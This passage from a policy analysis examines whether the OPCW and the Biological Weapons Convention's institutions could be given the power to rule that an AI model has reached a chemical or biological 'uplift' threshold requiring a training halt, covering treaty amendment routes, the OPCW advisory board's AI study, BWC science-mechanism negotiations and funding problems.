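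The majority's reply is in the decision's preamble, which lists the clauses it relied on. These include the Conference's power to decide on any matter related to the convention, its duty to review compliance, and the Secretariat's duties to verify and to report doubts. The most specific clause, in the treaty's Verification Annex, requires inspectors who investigate an alleged use to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The decision describes the Secretariat's new task in very similar words. On the Security Council, the reply is that naming a culprit is different from punishing one. The Secretariat reports its findings to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and the decision leaves coercive measures to the Security Council.

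Orakhelashvili (2020) gives a fuller version of the objection in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*. He points out that a decision can follow the voting rules and still be unlawful if the organisation lacked the power to take it. He then argues that verification is about whether states possess chemical weapons, while attribution is about what they did in a particular conflict. On his reading, the Conference could at most have set up its own attribution body, and could not give the job to the Secretariat.

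The distinction between possession and use is unconvincing, because the convention expressly provides for investigations of alleged use. His objection to involving the Secretariat must also account for the clause he quotes on functions that the Conference delegates. But he is right that a valid vote cannot create a power the convention does not grant, and this is a more serious problem for AI than it was for Syria. In 2018 the majority could cite a paragraph about the origin of any weapons used. No paragraph in the convention covers what software can do, so a decision on uplift would have to rest on the general wording about scope, object and purpose.

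McLeish reports that after losing the vote, China and Russia tried that November to send the plans for carrying out the decision to a working group, but failed by 82 votes to 30. The budget for the work also went to a vote and passed by 99 to 27. The review conference that month ended without an agreed final document, partly because of disputes over attribution, according to Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*.

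The OPCW nevertheless set up a team that named perpetrators, and states still disagree about whether it had the right to do so. In November 2025, the Russian Federation (2025) repeated that it does not recognise OPCW attribution as legitimate. Britain regards the question as settled. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* urged the Secretariat to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine under "already existing mandates".

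The vote shows that a majority can create a mandate that works without the losing side's acceptance. That is enough for attribution, because the OPCW can name a perpetrator whether or not the accused state agrees. A halt is harder to impose because the government of the country where the developer operates has to enforce it, and a government that voted against the mandate already has a reason to refuse.

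### Four ways to confer the power

States could use an agreed interpretation of a treaty, a decision of its parties, an amendment or a separate halt agreement to give a body the power to rule.

| Route | Requirements under the CWC | Requirements under the BWC | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed interpretation | Agreement of the parties; a majority can adopt a text, but its legal weight is then doubtful | Consensus at a review conference | It stretches "assistance" too far |
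| Decision of the parties | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote in the Conference | Consensus | It amends the treaty by the back door |
| Amendment | Yes votes from a majority of all parties, no votes against, and ratification by every state that voted yes | Acceptance by a majority of parties; binds only those that accept | AI does not belong in a weapons treaty |
| Separate halt agreement | Consent of the halt parties, and of the OPCW if they name it | Consent of the halt parties, and a consensus decision to change the ISU's mandate | The other members did not sign up for this work |

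An agreed interpretation seems like a modest step, and both regimes have adopted one. In 1996, Iran proposed amending the BWC to ban the use of biological weapons explicitly. The review conference instead recorded an understanding that use would in effect violate Article I. At the OPCW, a majority voted in 2021 for an "understanding" that police may not use aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system. Russia voted against it in the Executive Council, where *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2021) argued that the understanding's title showed it was not a decision.

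An outvoted state has some legal support in such a dispute. In its 2014 judgment on whaling, the International Court of Justice held that resolutions that some parties, including Japan, had not supported did not count as an agreement between the parties on what the whaling convention meant. An interpretation could establish that releasing certain models counts as prohibited assistance, but somebody would still need the power to decide which models those are.

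The parties could grant that power at the OPCW by a decision. The Conference could ask the Secretariat to assess models, or create a subsidiary organ to do so, and have the Executive Council consider the results. The 2018 dispute would almost certainly start again, and the objectors would have a better case this time. They would probably get support from beyond Russia's allies. According to Orakhelashvili, Ecuador argued in 2018 that any decision that might imply an amendment should be taken by consensus. The Conference still could not order a company, or its government, to stop training.

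An amendment would settle the legal question, but it is very unlikely to happen. Under Article XV of the CWC, a third of the parties must first support holding an amendment conference. There, 97 of the 193 parties would have to vote yes, and a single no would defeat the proposal. The 82 supporters of the 2018 decision would have been too few even if nobody had opposed them. If the amendment passed and all the states that voted for it ratified it, it would bind every party, including those that had stayed away. Article XV also has a quicker procedure, but it covers only administrative and technical changes to the annexes, so it could not be used to create a duty to halt AI training. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States used it in 2018 to propose listing the type of nerve agent used in Salisbury.

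Article XI of the BWC is easier to satisfy, since an amendment would take effect once 95 of the 189 parties had accepted it. But it would bind only the states that accepted it, so a government that wanted its developers to continue could stay out. No state has yet secured an amendment to the articles of either convention.

A separate halt agreement would avoid most of these problems. Its parties would define the trigger, accept the duty to stop and agree in advance to obey the body they named. Kalamanov complained in 2018 that others had imposed new obligations on states that had never accepted them. A government that had signed a halt agreement could not make that complaint. The agreement could also cover both chemical and biological weapons, so that one model would not need a separate ruling under each treaty.

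The body they named would also have to agree. The halt parties could ask the OPCW for an agreement, since its Executive Council can conclude agreements with states on its behalf if the Conference approves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has a firmer basis for outside work because its statute allows it to apply safeguards at the request of the parties to other agreements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on it to do so. The CWC has no such clause, so members opposed to AI work could argue that the OPCW has no power to accept such work.

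That argument would be partly about money, since all OPCW members normally share the organization's costs. Orakhelashvili considers the duty to pay for activities of doubtful legality an important reason to settle the legal question. Halt parties would therefore be wise to pay for the work themselves. The OPCW set a partial precedent when it planned to cover about €1.3 million of its 2019 attribution costs from voluntary contributions.

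The ISU is much less suitable, because it cannot take on duties by signing an agreement. All 189 BWC parties would have to let it do the work, including those that did not want to take part in the halt.

If the OPCW's members refused to let it issue rulings, halt parties that belong to the CWC could still ask the Director-General for scientific advice, which the Director-General can already draw on the SAB to give. The halt parties could then set up a body of their own to make the rulings.

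## The OPCW's scientific advisers and their study of AI

If the halt parties took a scientific question to the Director-General, the SAB would probably supply most of the answer. The board has followed AI for more than a decade, and in 2025 its AI working group spent a year on the subject. The group produced a competent survey of how AI is changing chemistry, but it did not try to measure how much a model adds to anyone's ability to make a weapon, because the Director-General had not asked it to.

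### How the board works

The Director-General appoints the board's members from people nominated by states parties. Members serve three-year terms and may not serve more than two in a row, so the membership changes steadily. Four new members had just joined at the time of the April 2025 session, according to the board's report (OPCW, 2025). The Director-General opened that session by talking about AI, but he also encouraged members to keep a broad perspective and outlined other topics.

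The board can also propose topics, which is how the AI study began. At its May 2024 session, the board heard seven briefings from outside speakers, on subjects that included machine learning and laboratory automation (OPCW, 2024). Members then recommended a working group on AI, and in July the Director-General agreed in a written reply to the Executive Council (OPCW, 2024). The group started work in January 2025 and reported in March 2026, 22 months after the board first asked for the group. By then, developers had replaced most of the models that were current at the start.

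The Director-General gave the group six technical areas to review and nine questions to answer. The questions include what AI newly makes possible, which "red flags" could reveal misuse, and which existing guardrails could help prevent it. None is about how much a particular model helps a particular kind of user. Halt parties who wanted to know that would have to persuade Dallafior, the current Director-General, to ask the group.

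A working group reports to the board, which reports to the Director-General, who then comments on the recommendations to governments, as in the OPCW (2025) response to the April 2025 session. Some advice leads to new institutions, such as the permanent advisory board on education and outreach, which the OPCW created after a working group on education recommended it in 2014.

Other advice has been slow to take effect. In April 2023, a working group on toxins recommended an informal network of laboratories to analyse them. In autumn 2026, the British government was still urging the OPCW to support such a network. If training could continue while governments considered advice about a model, a three-year delay would help the developer as much as a ruling in its favour.

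The AI working group settled disagreements by consensus. Its subgroups drafted separately, but all 15 members had to accept every finding and recommendation. Consensus works well enough for a proposal to hire data scientists, but it would work badly for a judgement as open to dispute as Anthropic's on CB-2, because one determined member could hold out until the group agreed on wording that meant very little. A group advising on uplift would do better to publish each member's estimate so that decision-makers could see how much the members disagreed.

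### The working group and its members

The OPCW had already held several events on AI. In April 2024 the Director-General met ten outside experts from IBM, Google DeepMind, Accenture and universities, according to AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with existential risks from AI. That October, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat with 190 participants from 46 states parties. The OPCW's account (2025) emphasises access to AI's benefits for all regions and help for developing countries. The OPCW also runs an AI Research Challenge, funded by the European Union and Britain, to find ways AI could strengthen the organisation's own capabilities, according to *What are the initiatives of OPCW*, a page on a website about The Hague.

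The working group's 15 members represented 14 states parties. Only three members sat on the SAB, and the others came from universities, the technology and chemical industries, and an army's defence centre. The group held three full meetings in 2025, including one in Shanghai in June.

They heard 26 presentations, 13 of them from invited experts, and met online every two weeks for most of the year. Four subgroups covered synthesis and automation, data handling, prediction and sensors, and simulation and training.

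The OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) records that China hosted the Shanghai meeting at a centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS countries. The United States and the European Union helped pay for the group's work. China and the United States had voted on opposite sides over attribution in 2018, so their support for the same study is encouraging, though it may have depended on the study being only advisory. Shampaine's *Emerging Technology*, a US statement to the Executive Council in October 2025, praised the invited speakers and said their credentials underscored the technical nature of the OPCW. A government that values the OPCW for being technical might be less pleased if the OPCW began ruling on American companies.

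The group's membership would also cause problems in a ruling. One member worked for Google DeepMind and led one of the four subgroups, according to the OPCW (2026) slides on the report. Another worked for Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning chemical syntheses. Such members are useful in a survey because they know the tools, but the DeepMind member would have to stand aside from a ruling on a model made by Google or a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied no members or invited speakers, but the group used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine members' contributions into draft text, which would also look odd if the group were ruling on Claude.

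### Planning a synthesis and carrying it out

The group's most relevant findings concern retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a desired molecule to simpler chemicals that can be used to make it. Chemists do this from experience and published work. AI tools learn reaction rules from large databases of past experiments, then propose whole routes, including the reagents and conditions for each step. In its report for the OPCW, the group concluded that these tools can lower the technical barriers to planning a synthesis and reduce the time it takes to find a workable route. Some are available with little or no check on who uses them, and anyone can run the open-source ones on their own computer.

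Better planning software does not supply the ingredients or specialised equipment needed to make a chemical weapon. The group listed access to these, and to supply chains, among the things that have held back illicit production, along with the experience needed to fix a failing reaction or scale it up.

Automated laboratories could supply some of the rest. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment. The group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last one. Most automated laboratories are still in advanced research settings, but commercial platforms and standard modules are making them easier to use.

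Someone who combined a planning tool with a remote cloud laboratory could, in principle, design and make a complex molecule without handling a chemical. Authorities that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity. But the laboratory's provider can check its customers, keep records and refuse jobs. The group cites a review of self-driving laboratories, which concluded that the security concerns are manageable if providers and governments take precautions early.

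This matters for an uplift trigger because the same model could give more uplift as laboratory services improve. Novices in the Hong trial had to do the laboratory work by hand, and hardly any finished the core tasks. If robots had done that work, the AI group might have done much better with the same models. A trial would therefore have to specify which services participants could use. Halting the training of new models would also do nothing about a cloud laboratory that began accepting anonymous customers.

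These findings rest mostly on reviews of published research. The best-known experiment the group cites is a 2022 study in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules. The model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some related to known chemical weapons. The result is alarming, but the researchers did not make the molecules or compare the model's users with chemists who lacked it, so the study does not measure uplift.

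The group also reports a study of software that predicts toxicity, covering 190,000 chemicals. The software was right 87% of the time on average across nine kinds of test (after balancing toxic and harmless chemicals), while repeated animal tests agreed with each other 81% of the time. Software this accurate would be most useful to a team looking for a new poison, a task closer to Anthropic's CB-2 than to CB-1. The group adds that public prediction tools make it increasingly feasible for people with little formal training in chemistry to pick out toxic candidates, but it cites no trial of novices to support this claim about uplift.

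### Signs of misuse

One recommendation asks the OPCW to draw up a list of signs that somebody is misusing AI, which national authorities could then use. The group suggests four possible signs:

- someone acquires or makes toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate reason
- a user of a synthesis platform makes unusual patterns of queries
- a user hides their identity when sending sensitive queries to a tool
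- someone rapidly develops new ingredients or intermediate chemicals for a synthesis

Secretariat staff might refine the list in workshops with experts from states parties. The group wants them to keep updating it as AI changes.

Such a list could help catch people, but it has gaps. The company running a platform can see unusual queries, but a national authority usually cannot unless the company reports them. If someone runs an open-source tool at home, nobody else can see their queries. A pharmaceutical chemist may also develop new intermediates quickly, so the last sign means little unless the reason for the work is known.

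The signs also concern what users do, whereas an uplift trigger concerns what a model enables them to do. People could misuse a model that gave them almost no uplift, so a long record of suspicious queries would be a reason to examine a model more closely but could not show that it had reached a trigger. A model could also give a great deal of uplift before anyone misused it.

### What the group left to others

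The group did not run an uplift trial, and none of its 16 recommendations sets a threshold or asks the OPCW to test frontier models. It comes closest when it discusses "red-flag" tests, which check for dangerous capabilities before a model's release. The group takes this idea from research on biological AI models and suggests that similar tests might suit AI tools for chemical synthesis, but it assigns them to the companies that provide the tools.

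A red-flag test can show that a model proposes a workable route to a nerve agent, but it can't show how much uplift that gives. Because the test comes before release, training may already have finished by the time anyone sees the result.

| Task | Who would do it, in the group's view |
|---|---|
| Test AI tools for dangerous capabilities before release | The companies that provide them |
| Check users' identities and block dangerous requests | The companies that provide the tools |
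| List the providers of AI synthesis tools and warn them about the risks | The Secretariat |
| Draw up a list of signs of misuse | The OPCW, perhaps in workshops with national experts |
| Recognise misuse | National authorities |
| Develop certification standards to prevent misuse in chemistry | The OPCW could contribute |
| Rule that a model has reached a limit | Nobody |

The group wrote that the OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI", although it thought the organisation should do more than watch. The OPCW slides describe the analysis as policy-neutral, with political considerations left to the Director-General and states parties. Halt parties that asked the board whether an uplift figure was too high would therefore be asking for a kind of judgement that its working group deliberately avoided.

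Two of the recommendations move towards testing. One is for the OPCW to build the ability to evaluate automated laboratories, through technical assessments and exercises based on real uses. The other is for the Secretariat to use AI planning tools to look for new routes to known chemical weapons, especially routes that avoid controlled chemicals. To turn this second exercise into an uplift test, the Secretariat would also have to check whether the routes would work and give the same task to similar chemists without the tools.

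Developers' tests for chemical weapons are weaker than their tests for biological ones, so the OPCW's advisers could be most useful in helping to design better stand-in tasks or judging whether a model's answers would work in a laboratory. The board would need help with other parts of the work. The group noted that many important advances in AI come from outside chemistry, which makes them harder for an organisation of chemists to assess. But 12 of the group's 15 members came from outside the board, so a future group could include statisticians and people who test AI models for a living.

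The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) lists 5 to 8 May 2026 as the dates of the board's next session after the report. Under the terms of reference, the board and the Director-General would review the group's work and decide whether it should continue. Carrying out all 16 recommendations would give the OPCW better software, better-informed staff and closer contacts with AI companies, but no procedure for deciding whether a frontier model had reached a trigger.

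### Money, staff and the laboratory

The OPCW cannot currently afford its existing work. On 23 November 2026, Dallafior told the Conference that member states still owed about €20 million of that year's contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that she had asked every division of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027. She also warned that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January unless the money arrived very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

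The United States appears to owe most of the missing money. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) quotes an email in which Dallafior told staff that the OPCW's largest contributor had not paid in full. Gregory Koblentz, an American weapons expert, told Reuters that by October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for 2026. If it has paid nothing since, its debt accounts for about two thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW has already used up a reserve of €8 million. Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026) reports that a State Department spokesperson would not discuss specific payments but said that the United States attached great importance to the OPCW's mission and to efficient use of its budget.

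The OPCW could afford uplift trials in a normal year. It has a budget of about €83 million ($91 million) and roughly 500 staff. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million, about 2% of that budget, so running two a year, as METR suggests, would take about 4%. But that would be a large new expense for an organisation that may have to postpone destroying chemical weapons newly found in Syria.

Finding the right staff would also be difficult. The AI working group called AI expertise critical and urged the Secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers, mainly to work on the OPCW's own systems. About 90 states submit declarations of their chemical activities, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting, so staff have to type in the data. The group proposed using AI to process these declarations and training five to ten of the OPCW's existing experts to oversee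 such systems. People hired for this work might not know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

The OPCW is better equipped on the chemical side. Staff analyse samples at its laboratory in the Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague, where the working group held its third meeting. The OPCW can also call on designated laboratories in member states. The centre could probably host a chemical version of the Hong trial using harmless substances, provided someone else designed the AI side and paid for it.

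Outside funding already supports much of the OPCW's work on AI, including the working group and the research challenge. But it offers limited protection in a budget crisis. The Times of Israel reports that the December pause includes activities partly funded by voluntary contributions. If halt parties paid for uplift work themselves, they would need to cover its full cost in advance and keep the money separate from the regular budget. The United States has just shown how much one late payer can affect the OPCW's work. Without these safeguards, a government whose company was facing a ruling could stop the uplift work by paying late.

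## Scientific review under the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC has no standing group of scientists like the SAB. If halt parties asked today whether a model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, nobody in the regime would be responsible for answering. States parties have spent almost four years negotiating a science mechanism that could consider such a question, and their last scheduled week of talks begins on 7 December 2026. Even if they finish, the mechanism's two permanent bodies would together hold only ten days of formal meetings a year and could only give advice.

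### The unit in Geneva

The ISU spends much of its time supporting meetings. During the Working Group's August 2026 session, its staff sent delegations a new draft of the report almost every night. They also run a sponsorship programme that brought 33 experts from developing countries to Geneva that week, with money from five governments and the European Union. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) is the source for these details. It collects daily reports by Richard Guthrie, whose series on BWC meetings goes back to 2006.

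The unit also organises events on science and, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), produces technical briefs on emerging technologies. UNIDIR (2026) reports that the two organisations hosted two discussions during the August session. The programme published by UNODA (2026) also lists a briefing that week on AI and biological risk by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, arranged the 45-minute briefing for one morning, before the negotiations resumed. Such briefings are one of the few ways developers' evidence can reach the treaty's members, but no one is required to reach a conclusion afterwards.

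The ISU could not turn such a briefing into a finding, because none of its tasks lets it investigate a government or company, test a product or settle a scientific dispute.

The unit's staffing is also insecure. Its fourth post runs only from 2023 to 2027 and will lapse, along with the unit's mandate, unless the Tenth Review Conference renews both. The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft is inconsistent about how much the unit should grow. One passage adds three posts to cover all the new work in the draft, while another adds three for the science mechanism alone. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by February 2026 delegations had agreed on a paragraph about the unit's larger role but had left the number of staff blank.

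The draft would also add a 5% contingency to the convention's budget, use voluntary contributions to build a reserve equal to a year's costs, and offer payment plans to states three or more years behind. Some states evidently pay late under this convention, as they do at the OPCW in The Hague.

### How governments review science now

Before a review conference, governments can submit papers on scientific developments they consider relevant, and the convention's Implementation Support Unit (ISU) prepares background papers. According to the International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), scientific review relies on ad hoc expert panels and occasional national submissions. The council wants an independent scientific body that can bring in extra expertise when needed.

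Between review conferences, states have also held meetings of experts. The 2016 review conference could not agree on a programme of work and left the problem to the 2017 annual meeting. According to The Trench, a disarmament website, that meeting made science one of five themes for expert meetings from 2018 to 2020. The BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019) covers two days of discussion that summer and is presented as a factual report of the deliberations.

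A factual report would not help much with an uplift trigger. In the hypothetical trial, the developer calculated a ratio of 1.8 and its critic calculated 2.6. The report could accurately record both figures, and which delegations preferred each, without anyone deciding whether the two people with laboratory experience belonged in the trial.

### What the science mechanism would look like

The October 2025 draft sets out the basic design, and delegations have since changed parts of it. A Review Group would be open to all states parties, and each could nominate one expert. The group would meet for four days a year and make a broad first assessment of the year's topics. A smaller Reporting Committee would then study the same topics in two three-day meetings and write findings and recommendations. Its members would serve as individuals and could come from universities, research institutes, industry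 or the armed forces.

Narrower questions could go to temporary working groups of up to 15 people, including outsiders. All members would have to be citizens of states parties, so Israeli AI specialists, for instance, could not serve.

Review conferences would appoint the Reporting Committee from people nominated by governments. In February 2026, delegations agreed that it should have "up to 25" members and increasingly favored a plan in which the mechanism's chair would compile a list for the conference to adopt as a whole. Guthrie pointed out that the chair would then have to be in place before the conference that creates the mechanism. The first round would therefore need a special arrangement.

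Dividing the seats by region is also awkward. The BWC's three regional groups date from the Cold War, and Russia has declared itself a "Group of One", as CBW Events reported in 2025.

The October 2025 draft would draw the committee from the Review Group, where each state has one expert, so no country could have more than one committee member. The United States and China would each have to choose between sending a biologist and sending someone who tests AI models. A working group could include both, so it would be the better place for an uplift question.

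Under the same draft, the review conference would choose broad themes every five years, and the annual meetings of states parties could assign specific topics within them. The mechanism's remit would include scientific developments that pose a significant risk of being used for purposes the convention forbids. AI uplift easily fits that description, so the main difficulty would be getting governments to put it on the agenda.

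Both permanent bodies would adopt their reports by consensus but include minority views, so members would only have to agree that a report described their disagreement fairly. In the October draft, the committee would have presented its own report to the annual meeting. In August 2026, delegations agreed to route its reports through the Review Group, which would report to states parties every year and give each review conference a five-year compilation. The committee's independent experts would therefore report through a larger body in which every government may have a nominee.

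States parties' regular contributions would pay for the scheduled meetings and for committee members to take part. Temporary working groups could also use voluntary contributions. The draft includes no laboratory or budget for experiments, so the mechanism would need a donor to commission a study like the $1.9 million Hong trial.

### Four years of negotiation

The Ninth Review Conference in 2022 asked the Working Group to recommend two mechanisms, one for science and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology, and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The science mechanism progressed faster at first. By 2024, the chair had proposed the two permanent bodies for science, and delegations seemed to consider this plan more mature than the cooperation plan, according to CBW Events.

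The talks broke down in December 2024 without agreement on either mechanism. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2024) then scheduled two more sessions, in August and December 2025. In August delegations worked from a single text covering all the topics, which became the October draft. By the end of the December session they had agreed on about half of a later version, as CBW Events reported, but had missed the 2025 target.

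They added a session at short notice in February 2026, using a week they had planned for August. That week, the share of the text that was at least informally agreed rose from about 60% to 75%. Guthrie wrote that a few delegations were holding up progress, and that few of the diplomats present had taken part in the briefings on scientific advice before the 2022 conference. Most of the other participants in those briefings had moved to new postings.

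When the August 2026 session opened, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, wanted delegations to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal talks, but several refused. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Russia would not agree to several science paragraphs until other delegations accepted a paragraph elsewhere in the draft. Meyer ended the first day early and told delegates to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious.

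The rest of the week went better. Small groups met behind closed doors, and by the end states had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. But agreement on any paragraph is provisional until states accept the whole report, and the remaining text includes the words "by consensus", which appear in several places. Meyer had set those words aside as too divisive. The table shows the position at the end of the August session unless it gives an earlier date.

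| Subject | Provisionally agreed | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | Four days a year for the Review Group and six for the committee, in person in Geneva | None reported |
| Committee members | Up to 25, with provision for replacements | Whether decisions on membership need consensus; whether to mention gender and geographical balance |
| Temporary working groups | They may be set up for a specific time, with 60 days' notice that members can agree to shorten | How far governments must approve their work (open in February) |
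| Reports | Annual reports to states parties and a compilation for each review conference | What the annual meeting may do with them |
| Conflicts of interest | Experts serve as individuals | Whether they must declare their interests (open on 18 August) |
| Renewal | Each review conference reviews the mechanism and decides whether to renew it | Whether renewal needs consensus |
| ISU staff | A larger role for the unit | How many people it would employ |

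The opposition comes from more than one side. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. But on 18 August, only the United States refused to accept wording on gender and geographical balance, which many others regard as standard UN language. On the last day, Panama called deleting that wording unacceptable, according to a second United Nations transcript.

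States also disagreed about how often reports should be considered. Britain argued that holding five annual reports for one review conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Russia later cited Article XII, which gives the review of new science to the review conference. Britain was right about AI, which changes too fast for a five-year wait. ChatGPT did not exist five years before the August session. The compromise on annual reports is one of the session's more useful results, although it leaves open whether the annual meeting could act on the reports.

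Disputes that have little to do with science could still block the scientific review mechanism. Many delegations pair it with the cooperation mechanism, which raises arguments about trade sanctions, export controls and which donors may contribute. Guthrie considers sanctions probably the hardest issue in the negotiation.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic about December. He also warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have wondered whether to move work on biological weapons to another forum. Guthrie suggests that an obvious candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

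As of 4 December 2026, the Working Group has not reached an outcome. If it adopts its report on 11 December, the annual meeting the following week will set dates for the Tenth Review Conference, which would consider the recommendations in 2027. Meyer has suggested looking for ways to let that conference put some decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise, those decisions might have to wait for the next review conference, in 2032.

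### Who declares an interest

The dispute over conflicts of interest could matter a great deal for advice on AI. The October 2025 draft would require experts to disclose any conflict to the mechanism's chair, who could ask them to stand aside. In August, Russia said no such rule was necessary because nomination by a state party was the best guarantee of trust. India suggested making declarations voluntary, and Panama answered that this could undermine the mechanism.

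Meyer asked what would happen if an expert lied, and whether the expert or the nominating government would be to blame. Nobody had a complete answer, but Britain proposed that the chair of the relevant body review the membership of anyone who submitted an inaccurate statement. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, said that scientists routinely declare interests and that a declaration is not a punishment. The United States added that the people with the most useful experience often have conflicts of interest, so governments should know about those conflicts when they read the advice.

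The American argument is especially strong for AI, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for or contract with the companies that build them. Excluding them all would leave a working group short of expertise. But if a group that included developers' employees concluded that a model gave little uplift, governments would need to know which companies employed them. Russia's alternative would offer little reassurance, since the government that nominated an expert might also want a developer in its own country to keep training models.

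### The trial run in Trieste

In February 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, for a trial run of a BWC advisory mechanism, with AI as the subject. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, participants played the chair, vice-chairs, rapporteurs, scientific adviser and ISU. The scientific adviser drafted a report overnight, and the group revised it several times based on its discussions.

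The organisers concluded from the exercise that the mechanism would need social scientists as well as life scientists, transparent deliberation, and protection for its independence and objectivity. They also acknowledged that they had worked much faster than an advisory body normally would.

The advice about social scientists is particularly relevant to uplift trials because they are experiments on people. A virologist can judge whether a laboratory task resembles a step towards a weapon, but the group would also need someone who knew how to recruit comparable participants, keep the control group from using AI tools and decide in advance how to handle dropouts.

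The Trieste meeting is reasonable evidence that a large international group can discuss AI and produce a text quickly, but much weaker evidence that such a group could determine whether a particular model had doubled novices' success rate. Experts drafting a report overnight have to rely on what they already know or have read, whereas participants in the Hong trial worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. The experts in Trieste also faced less pressure than a body making actual rulings would, because no government risked losing a training run over their wording.

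### How long an answer would take

Suppose the mechanism exists and a government asks in April 2028 whether a new model has reached a biological uplift trigger. Under the October 2025 draft's timetable, the annual meeting could assign the topic in December 2028. The Review Group would meet by about March 2029, and the committee would hold its two meetings later that year. Governments would receive the report in December 2029, 20 months after the government asked.

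Anthropic assessed three models for biological and chemical risks between June and September 2026. If that pace roughly continues, a report in December 2029 would cover a model that most users had stopped using long before.

A temporary working group could be faster. Under the October draft, the chair could propose one at any time, and it would go ahead if no government objected by a deadline (a "silence procedure") and there was enough money. With 60 days' notice for its first meeting, a group proposed in April 2028 could perhaps report to that December's annual meeting. That would be slow for a halt decision but fast enough for a question about how to design a trial. However, the developer's government could block the group by objecting.

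The mechanism would also depend on evidence from others, because the draft gives it no right to examine a company's models or data. At a UNIDIR event in August, a speaker from RAND presented an index that grades the risk of specialised biological AI tools, such as those that design proteins. A working group could review the method behind such an index much more easily than it could build one.

### Strictly advisory

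Speakers at UNIDIR's other event agreed that any science mechanism for the BWC should remain "strictly advisory". They drew on the experience of the SAB, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers and the International Science Council. The October 2025 draft likewise describes the mechanism as "not intended to possess decision-making authority or rights on matters of policy".

This limit makes sense because a government would have a strong incentive to nominate someone loyal if the committee's findings could stop the country's leading AI company from training its next model. An advisory committee can also be candid about disagreement. Speakers at the event noted that recording dissent is often more useful than hiding it, and this is true of evidence as uncertain as the results of the Hong trial.

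Halt parties could try to get around the limit by promising in their own agreement to stop training whenever the committee reported that a model had reached the trigger. The committee would still only advise the BWC's members, but its report would have the effect of a ruling for halt parties.

A serious problem with this arrangement is that the committee could adopt a report without making a clear finding. For example, if 22 members thought that the model had reached the trigger and three disagreed, the committee could adopt by consensus a report that accurately described both views. The halt agreement would need its own rule for what counts as a finding, such as agreement by at least 20 members. The committee would also have to record how many members held each view, which the October draft does not require.

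The halt agreement would also have to specify what happens if no report appears. If training could continue in the meantime, the developer's government would benefit from keeping the topic off the agenda. If training had to stop until a report appeared, a rival government would benefit from blocking the report. Either government could do this as a party to the BWC without taking on the obligations of the halt agreement.

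Halt parties would do better to ask the mechanism general questions about method. It could advise on whether producing a harmless virus is a good stand-in for making a dangerous one, which laboratory skills should disqualify someone as a "novice", or how many participants a trial needs. The answers would remain useful for several generations of models, so a wait of a year or more would do less harm. Governments would have less reason to block them because they wouldn't name any company. Halt parties could then write the answers into their trigger and have their own body rule on each model.

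## Opening a case and getting the evidence

Before a body can rule on a model, someone has to open a case and obtain evidence that is mostly on the developer's computers. The chemical convention has detailed procedures for disputes, some with deadlines in hours, while the biological convention has very few. But the chemical procedures deal with suspected breaches and direct inspectors to chemicals and equipment, so they would produce little of the evidence an uplift case needs.

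### Questions and routine inspections under the chemical convention

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state party that is worried about another's compliance can ask it for clarification, and the other state has ten days to answer. It can also go through the Executive Council, which forwards the request within 24 hours and sets the same ten-day limit. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts, who examine "all available information and data" and write a factual report. A state that still has doubts after 60 days can ask for a special session of the Conference, which requires the support of a third of the members.

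This is the most plausible way for an uplift case to begin. A state may ask about any situation "which may be considered ambiguous", and the experts may come from outside the Secretariat if it has no suitable staff. A government could therefore ask the United States whether a model helps people make nerve agents, and the Director-General could recruit AI model testers to study the reply. But these experts would have no right of access to the model or to the developer's unpublished results. If the US government replied by forwarding the company's public safety report, the experts might have little else to examine.

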